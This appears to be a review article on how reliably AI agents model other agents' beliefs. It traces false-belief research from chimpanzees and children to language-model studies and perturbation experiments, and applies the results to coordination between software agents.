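# How reliably AI agents can model the beliefs, intentions and state of other AI agents

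## What an agent must know about another agent

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then, much more extensively, in young children. It now matters for software too, because companies use language models as agents that write code, search for information and operate other programs, often with several working on the same job. One agent (the modelling agent) can undo or duplicate the work of another (the target agent) if it is wrong about what the target has seen or is about to do. It is hard to test whether today's agents understand each other, because an agent can also answer correctly about another through luck or habit.

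### Belief, intention and state in a language-model agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it almost identically. On each turn, the model receives a body of text, its context, and produces more text, which may include a command to open a file, run a test or send a message. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins. The context holds the agent's instructions, tool descriptions, the messages so far and the results of earlier commands. The agent's only other sources of information are what the model learned in training and whatever the agent has saved in files.

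Belief-desire-intention agents, an older type, keep their beliefs and intentions as separate entries that a programmer can look up. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) lists several programming languages for these agents. A language-model agent keeps no such entries, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from its context and behavior. As a working definition, an agent believes a claim if its context, saved notes or training supplies the claim and the agent would act on it. This definition implies nothing about inner experience.

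An agent may have received a piece of information and still not act on it. Models recall what is in their context less accurately as it grows longer, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic reports it in every model, though it is milder in some. A warning that arrived two hundred messages ago is still in the context, but it may have little influence on the agent's next command.

An agent's intention is the goal in its instructions, plus any plan or to-do list it has written for itself. Its current state is everything else that affects what it can do next, including its permissions (which files it may change and which commands it may run) and its unfinished actions, such as a command that has not yet returned a result.

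All of these change as the agent works, and not only because it learns new things. Contexts have a maximum length, and Anthropic's guide describes several ways to work around the limit. One is compaction, in which the model summarises a nearly full context and continues from the summary. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool results, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. An agent can therefore lose a fact it held earlier. Saved notes can become outdated, because they stay in place after the facts they record have changed. Agents also tend to store a file path or web link instead of the material itself and load the material when they need it, which saves space but depends on the path or link staying correct.

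### Why one agent cannot simply look

Each agent has its own context, which other agents don't see by default, even within a single product. In the arrangement Anthropic's guide describes, a lead agent hands tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the lead agent sees only the summary it returns, which is perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

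Companies deliberately keep their agents' internals hidden from one another. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that Google published in April 2025 for agents that delegate work to one another, and more than 150 organisations now support it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a client has no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. The client gets a card listing the agent's skills, an identifier for the task, and the task's current state. One of the nine possible states, "working", covers most of the time when something could go wrong. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that the opacity protects private data and intellectual property. Those reasons are unlikely to go away, so an agent that needs to know what another believes will usually have to ask or infer it.

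### Tests that separate a belief from the facts

The study of inferences about mental states began with Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody observes mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah, watched short videos of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the person had to unload heavy blocks from a box before moving it.

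Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that Sarah understood what the person wanted and credited the person with knowing how to get it. They acknowledged that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would do herself in that position, which would require her to understand the person's purpose but not what the person knew. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. More fundamentally, the actor in the videos was not mistaken about anything, and when a belief matches the facts, an observer can predict the behaviour from the facts alone. Bloom and German (2000) describe the remedy, which is to have the observer predict what someone will do because of a false belief. Psychologists call this a false-belief test, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first one for children in 1983.

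The best-known version is the Sally-Anne story, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out with dolls in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Children begin to pass around the age of four, and younger ones usually say the box, where the marble is.

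Two further questions check that the child followed the story. The reality question is where the marble is now. A child who missed the move would also say that Sally will look in the basket, because that is the only location the child knows about, but would get the reality question wrong. The memory question is where the marble was at the beginning, and it helps identify children who get Sally's belief wrong because they have lost track of the story. The extra questions also make it harder to pass by guessing. With two places to choose from, a child who guesses gets the belief question right half the time, but all three right only one time in eight.

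The other standard form is the unexpected-contents test. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties sweets and asks what is inside. The child says Smarties, but the experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains pencils, then asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. Three-year-olds tend to say pencils, and most cannot recall that they themselves expected Smarties a moment earlier (Barreau, 1999). In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) tested whether such failures might come from forgetting the facts, not knowing what people normally expect, or misreading the question, and argued instead for a gap in the child's concept of belief. The test differs from Sally-Anne in the source of the mistake. Sally has a stale belief, which was true until Anne moved the marble, while the label misleads the person who sees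 the closed tube from the start.

A child could pass both tests without representing anybody's belief, by following the rule that anyone who missed part of the story will get it wrong. Researchers check for this shortcut with a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character sees the object being moved and so knows where it is. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) reports that three-year-olds pass the control and fail the false-belief test, children from about four to seven often do the reverse, and only from eight to ten do children pass both. Sceptics think the children who fail the control are using the shortcut, since in many control stories the character also leaves the scene at some point.

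Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suspected that the question was too trivial and that older children looked for a catch. They varied how they posed the problem across seven experiments. The difficulty vanished in a version without words and, under some conditions, when the experimenter warned that some questions were meant for much younger children. It persisted when the person asking did not know the answer. On balance, this favours their explanation over the sceptics', at least for children. A failed control is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the subject used the shortcut.

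Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. The order of an attribution is the number of minds nested in it. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first order, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is second order. Perner and Wimmer studied second-order attribution in children aged five to ten in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*. Adults do not go much further. According to Premack and Woodruff, people become uncomfortable at about four steps.

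### The moved configuration file

The Sally-Anne story has a close equivalent in everyday software work. Suppose agents A and B are working on the same program. B has to lengthen a timeout and has noted that the setting is in `config/database.yaml`. While tidying up the project, A moves the file to `deploy/database.yaml`, and nobody tells B.

B now has a stale belief, because its context still holds the old path and no sign of the change. What B does next depends on this belief, its intention and its state. If B is about to read the file, the command will fail, and B will probably notice the error, search for the file and find it. If B is about to write a fresh copy of the file, the outcome may be worse. Many tools create a file when none exists at the given path, so the write succeeds and the project now has two configuration files. The program goes on using the one that B did not change,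 while B sees no error and reports success. If B has already started a long-running command with the old path in it, that command will keep using the old path even after B learns the new one.

A can send B a message, leave a link at the old path that redirects to the new one, delay the move until B has finished, or do nothing. A message helps only if B reads it before acting, and an agent in the middle of a command typically reads nothing until the command returns. The link works whatever B believes, but it leaves clutter, which partly defeats the purpose of tidying up.

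The unexpected-contents test also has a counterpart among agents. Agents infer a file's purpose from its name and folder, and Anthropic's guide encourages this. For example, a file called `test_utils.py` suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another among the core code. If agent A opens `database.yaml` and finds only obsolete settings, agent B, which has seen only the name, will still take the file for the live configuration. A can predict this only by setting aside what it has read.

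The example also shows when an agent needs to reason about second-order beliefs. Suppose B finds the move in the project's change log, and A does not know that B has looked there. A thinks that B thinks the file is at the old path. B needs to recognize this second-order belief to understand why A has just left a link in a folder that should be empty, and to tell A that it can remove the link.

### Four steps, and the gaps between them

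To deal well with agent B, agent A has to infer what B believes from what B has seen (its information access), use that to predict what B will do, and then choose its own action. The move is the same in every row below, but the right answers differ.

| What B has seen | What B believes | What B will probably do | What A should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old path, and nothing since | The file is at the old path | Write to the old path | Warn B before it writes, or leave a link |
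| The old path, then a notice of the move | The file is at the new path | Write to the new path | Nothing |
| The old path, which is in its saved notes, and a notice that compaction has since removed | The file is at the old path | Write to the old path | Repeat the notice and ask B to correct its notes |
| Only the instruction to change the timeout | Nothing definite about the location | Search for the file and find it | Nothing |

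The second row is a true-belief control. An agent that assumes others are always out of date would do well on the first row but send B a needless warning in the second. In the third row, A's records show that it sent the notice and B received it, but A could still be wrong about what B believes even if it is right about everything B has seen.

Success at one step does not establish success at the next. Call and Tomasello (2008), reviewing thirty years of work after Premack and Woodruff, found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others see, know and want, but none at that time that they understand false beliefs. A 2016 eye-tracking experiment later suggested that apes do anticipate actions based on false beliefs. Adults easily answer the Sally-Anne question, but Boaz Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues found that they often fail to use the same ability when interpreting what a speaker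 means. Researchers on language models similarly distinguish literal theory of mind (stating another agent's beliefs or behaviour correctly when asked) from functional theory of mind (acting suitably without being asked).

The third step, from belief to behaviour, requires an idea of how the target reasons, which tracking alone cannot supply. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about another agent should start by simulating it with its own thinking. A would ask itself what it would do with B's instructions and context. This may work well if the two run on the same model and A can keep its own knowledge of the new path out of the simulation. Three-year-olds fail to set aside their own knowledge in this way with the marble. The fourth step involves costs and timing. Where both agents steer one running process, it also requires a picture of that process (a process model) and knowledge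 that both agents know they share (common ground).

Small error rates compound along such a chain. If A had a 90% chance of being right at each step, given that it was right at the earlier ones, it would get all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A could still act correctly more often than that, because some actions are safe whatever B believes. For example, an agent that leaves a link behind every time it moves a file will rarely cause trouble, even if it doesn't model other agents at all.

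## Scores on false-belief tests, and what small changes to the stories do to them

Language models take false-belief tests as short written stories. The story usually states what the character has seen, and the model never has to act on its answer, so the test measures only how well the model predicts a character's behaviour from the information available to that character.

Models from before late 2022 mostly failed false-belief tests. Scores then rose fast, and since early 2023 researchers have disagreed about why. The newer models might be tracking what the characters believe, or they might have learned a pattern that happens to work on familiar stories. Much of the evidence comes from perturbations, small changes to a story that alter or preserve the right answer in a known way.

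### Forty tasks, scored all or nothing

The argument started with *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested eleven models on 40 false-belief tasks. Half were unexpected-contents stories, and half were moved-object stories like Sally-Anne. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models were trained on text collected before September 2021, so the stories are unlikely to have been in their training data.

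In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without opening it. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, so the correct word is "popcorn". In the second, she calls a friend to say what the bag she has just found is full of, and the correct word is "chocolate" because she has only read the label. Kosinski sampled 1,000 completions of each sentence from the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 and got the correct word every time.

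Each task also had three true-belief controls. In the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, or the label correctly says "popcorn", or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to make four more, and each of the eight had two sentences to complete. A model solved the task only if it got all 16 completions right. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would fail six of the eight stories, and one that chose at random between the two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

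ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-3-davinci-003, the best model of November 2022, and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%. Smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language, since human writing often describes people with differing beliefs. After early critics pointed out weaknesses in the stories, Kosinski revised them twice in 2023 and added the true-belief controls. All the scores fell, but the ranking of the models and the conclusions stayed the same. The journal *PNAS* published the final version of the paper in 2024.

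The scoring may make the jump from 20% to 75% look more abrupt than it was, because accuracy on single completions could have risen fairly gradually. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 90% of single completions right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. These figures are rough, since errors probably cluster in the harder stories.

ChatGPT-4's completions were least consistent on the popcorn control in which Sam had looked inside the bag before reading the label. In that story, 11.5% of them still had her telling her friend about chocolate, compared with close to zero when the label was correct or the cousin had phoned. The 11.5% was a small error rate on a single story, but later experiments found much larger errors of the same kind.

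### A wider battery, with people for comparison

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five kinds of test. These covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", in which a character lies, jokes or bluffs and the reader has to explain why. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. For the published tests, the researchers also wrote new items with the same logic, in case the models had memorised the old ones.

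The models and the people were nearly perfect on the false-belief stories, old and new. GPT-4 beat the human average on irony, hints and strange stories, and fell well short of it only on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not make this clear. When the researchers then asked whether the character more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. Apparently it could draw the inference but had avoided committing to an answer.

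LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the faux pas test, although it was the weakest of the three models elsewhere. In this test, the speaker never knows that their remark is offensive. When Strachan and colleagues wrote versions in which the remark implied that the speaker did know, GPT-4 and people changed their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2-70B did not. It seems to have been biased towards answering that characters didn't know, and the original test rewarded that bias.

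In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues tested models on more deeply nested beliefs, of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". They found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level.

### Ullman's alterations

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded to Kosinski's first version in the month it appeared with the paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He kept the outline of the standard stories but changed a detail to remove the reason for the false belief. In the unexpected-contents stories, the container is transparent, the character cannot read, a trusted friend has told her what is inside, or she filled and labelled the container herself. In the moved-object stories, the hiding places are transparent, the object sits on them instead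 of in them, or the person who moves it phones the absent character to say so. In the last version, the story stays the same, but the question is about the person who moved the object.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) gives the text of one of these stories. A container in a freezer is full of ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, finds it, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. In the standard version, Anna knows only the label, so she thinks she has found jam, and since that delights her, she must love jam.

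If the container is transparent, Anna sees and recognises the ice cream inside when she reads the label. She will trust her eyes over the label, so she believes she has found ice cream. That belief delights her, so the answer is ice cream.

GPT-3.5 put a probability of 95% on the label in Ullman's transparent story. One story is weak evidence, so Natalie Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% of the transparent-container stories right. A model guessing at random between the two answers would be right about half the time. These models chose the label about four times in five, which suggests they were biased towards it.

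The reason newer models score higher is still in dispute. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a 2025 letter to *PNAS* by Pang, Pang and colleagues, proposed that companies had explicitly trained or engineered the models to solve such tasks, citing the sudden jump in scores. The letter applied a principle from animal research: prefer a simple explanation, such as learned association, until experiments have ruled it out. A model trained on false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs wherever the pattern recurs, and the letter proposed checking for this with a transparent container, whose contents the character can see. It also called for tests with a radically different structure, instead of just new names and objects, and suggested training older models on such tasks to see whether their scores jump too.

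The call for more varied tests is sound, but the check on explicit training is weaker than it seems. The jump in scores comes partly from Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring. A model could also learn the same bias from ordinary text, because stories that mention a misleading label are usually about someone it misleads. And a model might fail the transparent story for reasons that have little to do with false beliefs, such as a poor understanding of what people can see.

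### Which inference goes missing

Pi and colleagues wanted to find where the models' reasoning fails. They took 14 transparent-container stories and spelled out one inference at a time, because supplying a step should help if a model fails by missing it. They ran each version of each story 20 times on GPT-3.5 and 20 times on GPT-4, using 2023 releases of both models.

| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
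|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| The character looks at it after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| The character looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the models probably hadn't failed because they misunderstood the word. Stating that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, but both models remained below chance. When the story added that the character recognised the contents, GPT-4 recovered almost completely, but GPT-3.5 rose only to about chance.

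The researchers then tested two simpler explanations on GPT-4. The first was that the extra sentence helped by putting more distance between the label and the question. GPT-4 scored only 27% when a sentence of the same length had the character recognise what was written on the label. The second was that any mention of the character's mind would be enough. GPT-4 scored 56% when the character "visualizes" the contents, which is better than on the original story but far short of 90%.

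Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns, because the repaired stories were no closer in wording to the standard ones than the broken stories were. This seems right, but a sentence saying that the character recognises the contents nearly gives away the answer, because the model then only has to look up what is in the container. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge once the story stated it. GPT-4 often failed to infer that knowledge from what was in front of the character, an inference that Pi and colleagues call arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

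For software agents, inferring what another agent knows matters most. Agent A usually has only a log showing that agent B listed the contents of a folder, and must work out that B now knows what is in it. A rarely has a record that B recognised that the configuration file had moved.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that these alterations would not confuse anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested that assumption after a reviewer told them that their new stories followed the old formula too closely. The reviewer illustrated the point with a story, which is in the paper's peer-review file. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, with two concert tickets in the side pocket. While Anna is away, Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but she moves them to the front pocket only after Anna has come back. There is no mention of Anna watching. GPT-4 answered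 that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer admitted that the story might also mislead psychologists who had seen too many Sally-Anne tests and were skimming.

In response, the researchers wrote altered versions of three moved-object stories and gave them to the models and to 757 people, who each saw only one. The supplement to Strachan and colleagues reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly when the container was transparent, when the object sat on something instead of in it, and when a phone call announced the move. People also did badly in the first two cases. In one story, Lucy leaves a carton of orange juice on the cupboard, and Mia moves it onto the fridge while Lucy is at school. Lucy comes back and looks around the kitchen, where the juice is in plain view. Many people still said that she would look for it on the cupboard.

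These people presumably had a theory of mind. The researchers point out that in both versions that people failed, the character can correct her belief only after she returns, while the phone call corrects it beforehand. The wording may also have contributed to the failures, because the stories keep the standard sentence saying that Lucy does not know what happened while she was away, and a reader could take the question to mean where she will go first. The official answer depends on a reading that many competent adults did not adopt.

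The phone call is different because people handled it and the GPT models did not. If Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her, Lucy will look in the fridge. This is like agent A notifying agent B about the moved file, and the GPT-4 of 2023 would often have predicted that B would go to the old path anyway. However, ChatGPT-4 had passed a similar control in Kosinski's popcorn story. There, the cousin tells Sam what is in the bag now, whereas Mia says what she is going to do. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

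### Ten kinds of change, with and without step-by-step answers

Ullman gave only a few examples, and each study has adapted them differently. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, built a larger set. They started from seven situations, four with unexpected contents and three with a moved object, and altered each in up to ten ways. Five of the alterations came from Ullman and five were new. With Kosinski's controls and swapped objects, this gave 1,088 questions.

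The new alterations draw on different kinds of knowledge. In one, the object changes by itself. Charlie buys green mangos, which ripen and turn red without his knowing. In another, a sister who usually lies says what is in a bottle. In the most intricate, Esther shakes a gift box and can tell that it holds something small, like chocolate truffles or licorice. The card is from her parents, who are sure that she will like the present, and she once told them that she loves truffles and does not like licorice. The box contains licorice. Esther will expect truffles, but to predict this, the model has to infer what she thinks her parents know about her.

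The researchers tested six openly available models, released in 2023 and early 2024: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX. Each model answered once directly and once step by step, writing down the character's belief after every sentence of the story before answering. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the false-belief questions.

| Change to the story | Direct answer | Step by step |
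|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Question about another character's belief | 72% | 77% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% |
| Object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| Character relies on a past pattern | 51% | 52% |
| Character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| Contents inferred from the giver's knowledge | 38% | 26% |
| Known liar gives information | 36% | 61% |
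| Character cannot read or interpret the label | 35% | 27% |
| Object "on" instead of "in" | 33% | 24% |

Accuracy across the ten altered classes averaged about 47% with direct answers and 48% with step-by-step answers. Writing out the steps added 22 points on the standard stories but almost nothing on the altered ones overall, because large gains in some classes cancelled large losses in others. It helped most in stories with a known liar and in those with irrelevant details. It did the most harm in the stories about the ripening mangos and the gift box.

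Nickel and colleagues suggest that keeping a running record of beliefs helps a model organise a story, but that the model gives too little weight to an early detail that everything later depends on, such as a character being unable to read. They also found that answering step by step often made models worse at simple control questions, such as what is really in the container. In every model, correct steps tended to go with correct final answers, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. When a model got a question wrong, it had usually made a mistake in an earlier step.

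The paper describes a steep drop under perturbation for all six models, but this is true only of the step-by-step answers. With direct answers, the results were mixed. Llama 3 fell from 100% on the standard stories to about 62% over the whole set, and Mixtral and DBRX also fell clearly. Llama 2's drop was within the range of chance. Vicuna and Yi did slightly better over the whole set than on the standard stories, but only because they had failed most of the standard ones too, and altering a story reveals little about a model that already fails the original.

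The samples are also small. Each model answered between about 6 and 14 false-belief questions per class, so Llama 3's 43% on transparent containers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 67%. The overall drop is well supported for the better models, but the order of the classes in the table could easily change if the test were repeated. The researchers collected no human answers, and two of the hardest classes, transparent containers and changed prepositions, are the kinds that people also failed in the experiment by Strachan and colleagues.

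### Reasoning models are steadier, with one exception

Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, because the researchers could not control the form of the steps. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude, which they ran with its reasoning switched on and again with it off. Because Ullman's stories had been public for years, they wrote new ones on the same principles.

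All of these models passed the standard first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini got a second-order story wrong. On stories with up to five levels of nested mental states, Claude with reasoning answered every question correctly, and the others made a few errors.

The models' scores differed more on the altered stories. The researchers gave two points for a right answer with sound reasoning and one for a partial success, then scaled the total from 0 to 1. Claude with reasoning earned full marks in five of the seven kinds of alteration they scored. Without reasoning, it earned 70% of the marks. The other three reasoning models earned between 85% and 90%. All four reasoning models were right about the story in which a phone call announces a move, which people get right but GPT-4 had got wrong.

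Every model scored zero on the two remaining kinds, except GPT-5, which got half marks on the first. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the second, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Transparent containers and "on" instead of "in" are also the two changes that led people to make mistakes in 2024. De Haan and colleagues, who did not test people, suggest that the answer is obvious only to a reader who pictures the scene, and that a model has to derive it through several steps of verbal reasoning.

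Claude's written reasoning about the flower on the suitcase supports a less charitable reading. Claude lists the events correctly, calls the story a classic false-belief task, and concludes that Adu will look on the chest, which is the over-inference Pang and colleagues predicted. This is suggestive at best, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. But the models had no difficulty with a see-through shoe box in the same experiment, so transparency alone cannot explain their failures. They failed when the transparent object appeared in a story about someone who leaves and comes back.

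De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning training mostly makes a model more likely to find theory-of-mind answers that the underlying model could already reach with enough attempts, as earlier work found for mathematics and programming. They do not think it gives the model a new social ability. In one test story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it reversed itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box and written the label, which showed that it could reach the right answer despite missing it at first.

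This is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. Each model answered only 14 questions about the altered stories, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is not the same as the model Anthropic trained it from. The researchers describe a better test, which would give the underlying model many attempts at each story and check whether it ever solves the ones that the reasoning model solves.

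Results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories that includes true-belief questions, also give a reason to doubt that the reasoning models are steadier in every case. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published these results in 2025, and De Haan and colleagues reproduce them. In the table, GPT-4o is a conventional model, and the others are reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. "Effort" is a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers.

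| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini went from moderate to nearly perfect accuracy on false beliefs but lost the same amount on true ones, so its average did not change. It became more likely to call a character mistaken, but no better at telling which characters were. The larger o1 did improve on true beliefs with more effort, which de Haan and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt that effort is to blame. Even so, o1 at its best did much worse on true beliefs than GPT-4o, although the false-belief scores alone would suggest that the problem was solved.

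Like the older children, the models may have failed the true-belief questions because they treated them as trick questions. But these models often treated an informed character as uninformed, and for predicting another agent, that error matters more than its cause.

### How much one failure should count

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Defenders of the models reply that altered stories often require other abilities, such as a grasp of physical space, so a model may fail even if it can reason about beliefs. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observe in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the growing number of evaluations has not brought researchers closer to agreement.

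Which side is right depends on how often a model that tracks beliefs would fail the altered story. Suppose a model either tracks beliefs or habitually treats anyone who was absent as mistaken. Both kinds of model pass the standard Sally-Anne story, so even a hundred passes don't distinguish them. Suppose also that 95% of belief-trackers would pass an altered story, but only 20% of habit-followers would. A failure is then 16 times as likely from a habit-follower (80% against 5%), so one failure outweighs the hundred passes. But if the story is so awkward that only 30% of belief-trackers pass, the ratio drops to about 1.1 (80% against 70%), and a failure is nearly worthless as evidence.

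The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it is so important to test people on the same stories. On this reasoning, failures with transparent containers and changed prepositions in the moved-object stories are weak evidence against any model. GPT-4's failure on the phone call is substantial evidence against it, and the 2025 reasoning models' success there is substantial evidence in their favor. The low true-belief scores on ParaphrasedToMi may turn out to be the most serious evidence against reasoning models, but there are no human scores to compare them with.

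Explaining the scores as either tracking or habit is also too simple. A model that always took the absent or uninformed character to be wrong could not have solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, because it would have failed the controls. GPT-4 in 2023 could generally follow a character's knowledge when the story stated it, and often missed knowledge that the story only implied, though its trouble with the phone call does not quite fit this pattern. The reasoning models of 2025 closed much of the remaining gap. Their makers have since released stronger models, and these scores do not show how those would do on the same stories.

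For agents that work together, how often a model misjudges another agent's beliefs in the situations it actually meets matters more than whether it has theory of mind. Shared software resembles the transparent container more than the closed box. Agent B can usually find the moved file by listing the folder, so A has to judge whether B will look before it writes. A bias towards seeing false beliefs does less harm than the opposite bias when it leads only to needless warnings, but it is harmful when A redoes B's work or blocks B from continuing.

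## What produces the answers

How often an AI agent misjudges other agents in new situations depends on how it reaches its answers. It might have a general model of how beliefs and desires cause action, which should carry over to new situations because someone looking for a file acts on their beliefs in much the same way as someone looking for a marble. Or it might use a shortcut, such as predicting that another agent will return to wherever it last found an object. A shortcut works as long as new situations resemble the old ones. When they don't, the agent gives wrong answers that sound just as confident as its correct ones.

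Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models comes from confusing the claim that a model gives the same answers as people with the claim that it computes them in the same way. They note that a lookup table can give correct products without having learned to multiply. They also imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether an animal recognises its own reflection, without recognising anything.

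### A box, a basket and two film screenings

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for the general model. The researchers look for three properties that a theory of mind should have, even if it doesn't resemble the human version. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. It should be abstract, working the same way in different settings. And it should be consistent, using the same principles to infer mental states from an action as to predict the action.

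In their first task, Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside them, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The researchers wrote out all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

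Jason should cross the room only if he expects to find a fruit he likes in the basket and none in the box. If he likes only apples and believes that both containers hold only oranges, he has no reason to cross. The containers' actual contents should not affect the prediction. Under these rules, the basket is the right answer for 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, and the box is right for the rest, about 85% of them.

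The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of six sets of rules. One set weighed beliefs, desires and costs as a person would, and each of the others left something out. GPT-4o's predictions matched the full set most closely. They were also more accurate than those of the simplest set, which considers only the cost and always predicts the box, so GPT-4o must have correctly predicted in some cases that Jason would cross the room. Still, the simplest set is right 85% of the time without using beliefs, and all its mistakes are in the few cases where beliefs change the answer.

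The second task has the same logical structure. The character is at a foreign film festival and cannot speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The genres, action and romance, replace the fruits, and the wait replaces the walk. GPT-4o's answers again matched the full set of rules best, but less closely than in the first task. This time, the second-best match was a set that uses desires and costs but ignores beliefs.

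If GPT-4o applied one general model to both tasks, its answers in the first should predict its answers in the second almost perfectly. For predicted actions, the correlation was only 0.48. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the action and asked for the mental states behind it. The correlation between the two tasks was then 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when GPT-4o had to infer both together. The low correlation for desires is worrying for agents that work together, because an agent can often see what another is doing but has to infer its goal.

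The last check was for consistency within each task. Suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he believes the box holds only oranges and the basket holds apples. Given those beliefs, GPT-4o should predict the walk. The researchers also applied a stricter check using Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a mental state given an action is proportional to

P(action | mental state) × P(mental state).

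They used this to calculate what GPT-4o should infer, given its own action predictions, and compared that with what it did infer. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected on both checks, in both settings. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but falling short of near-perfect agreement is not enough to show that.

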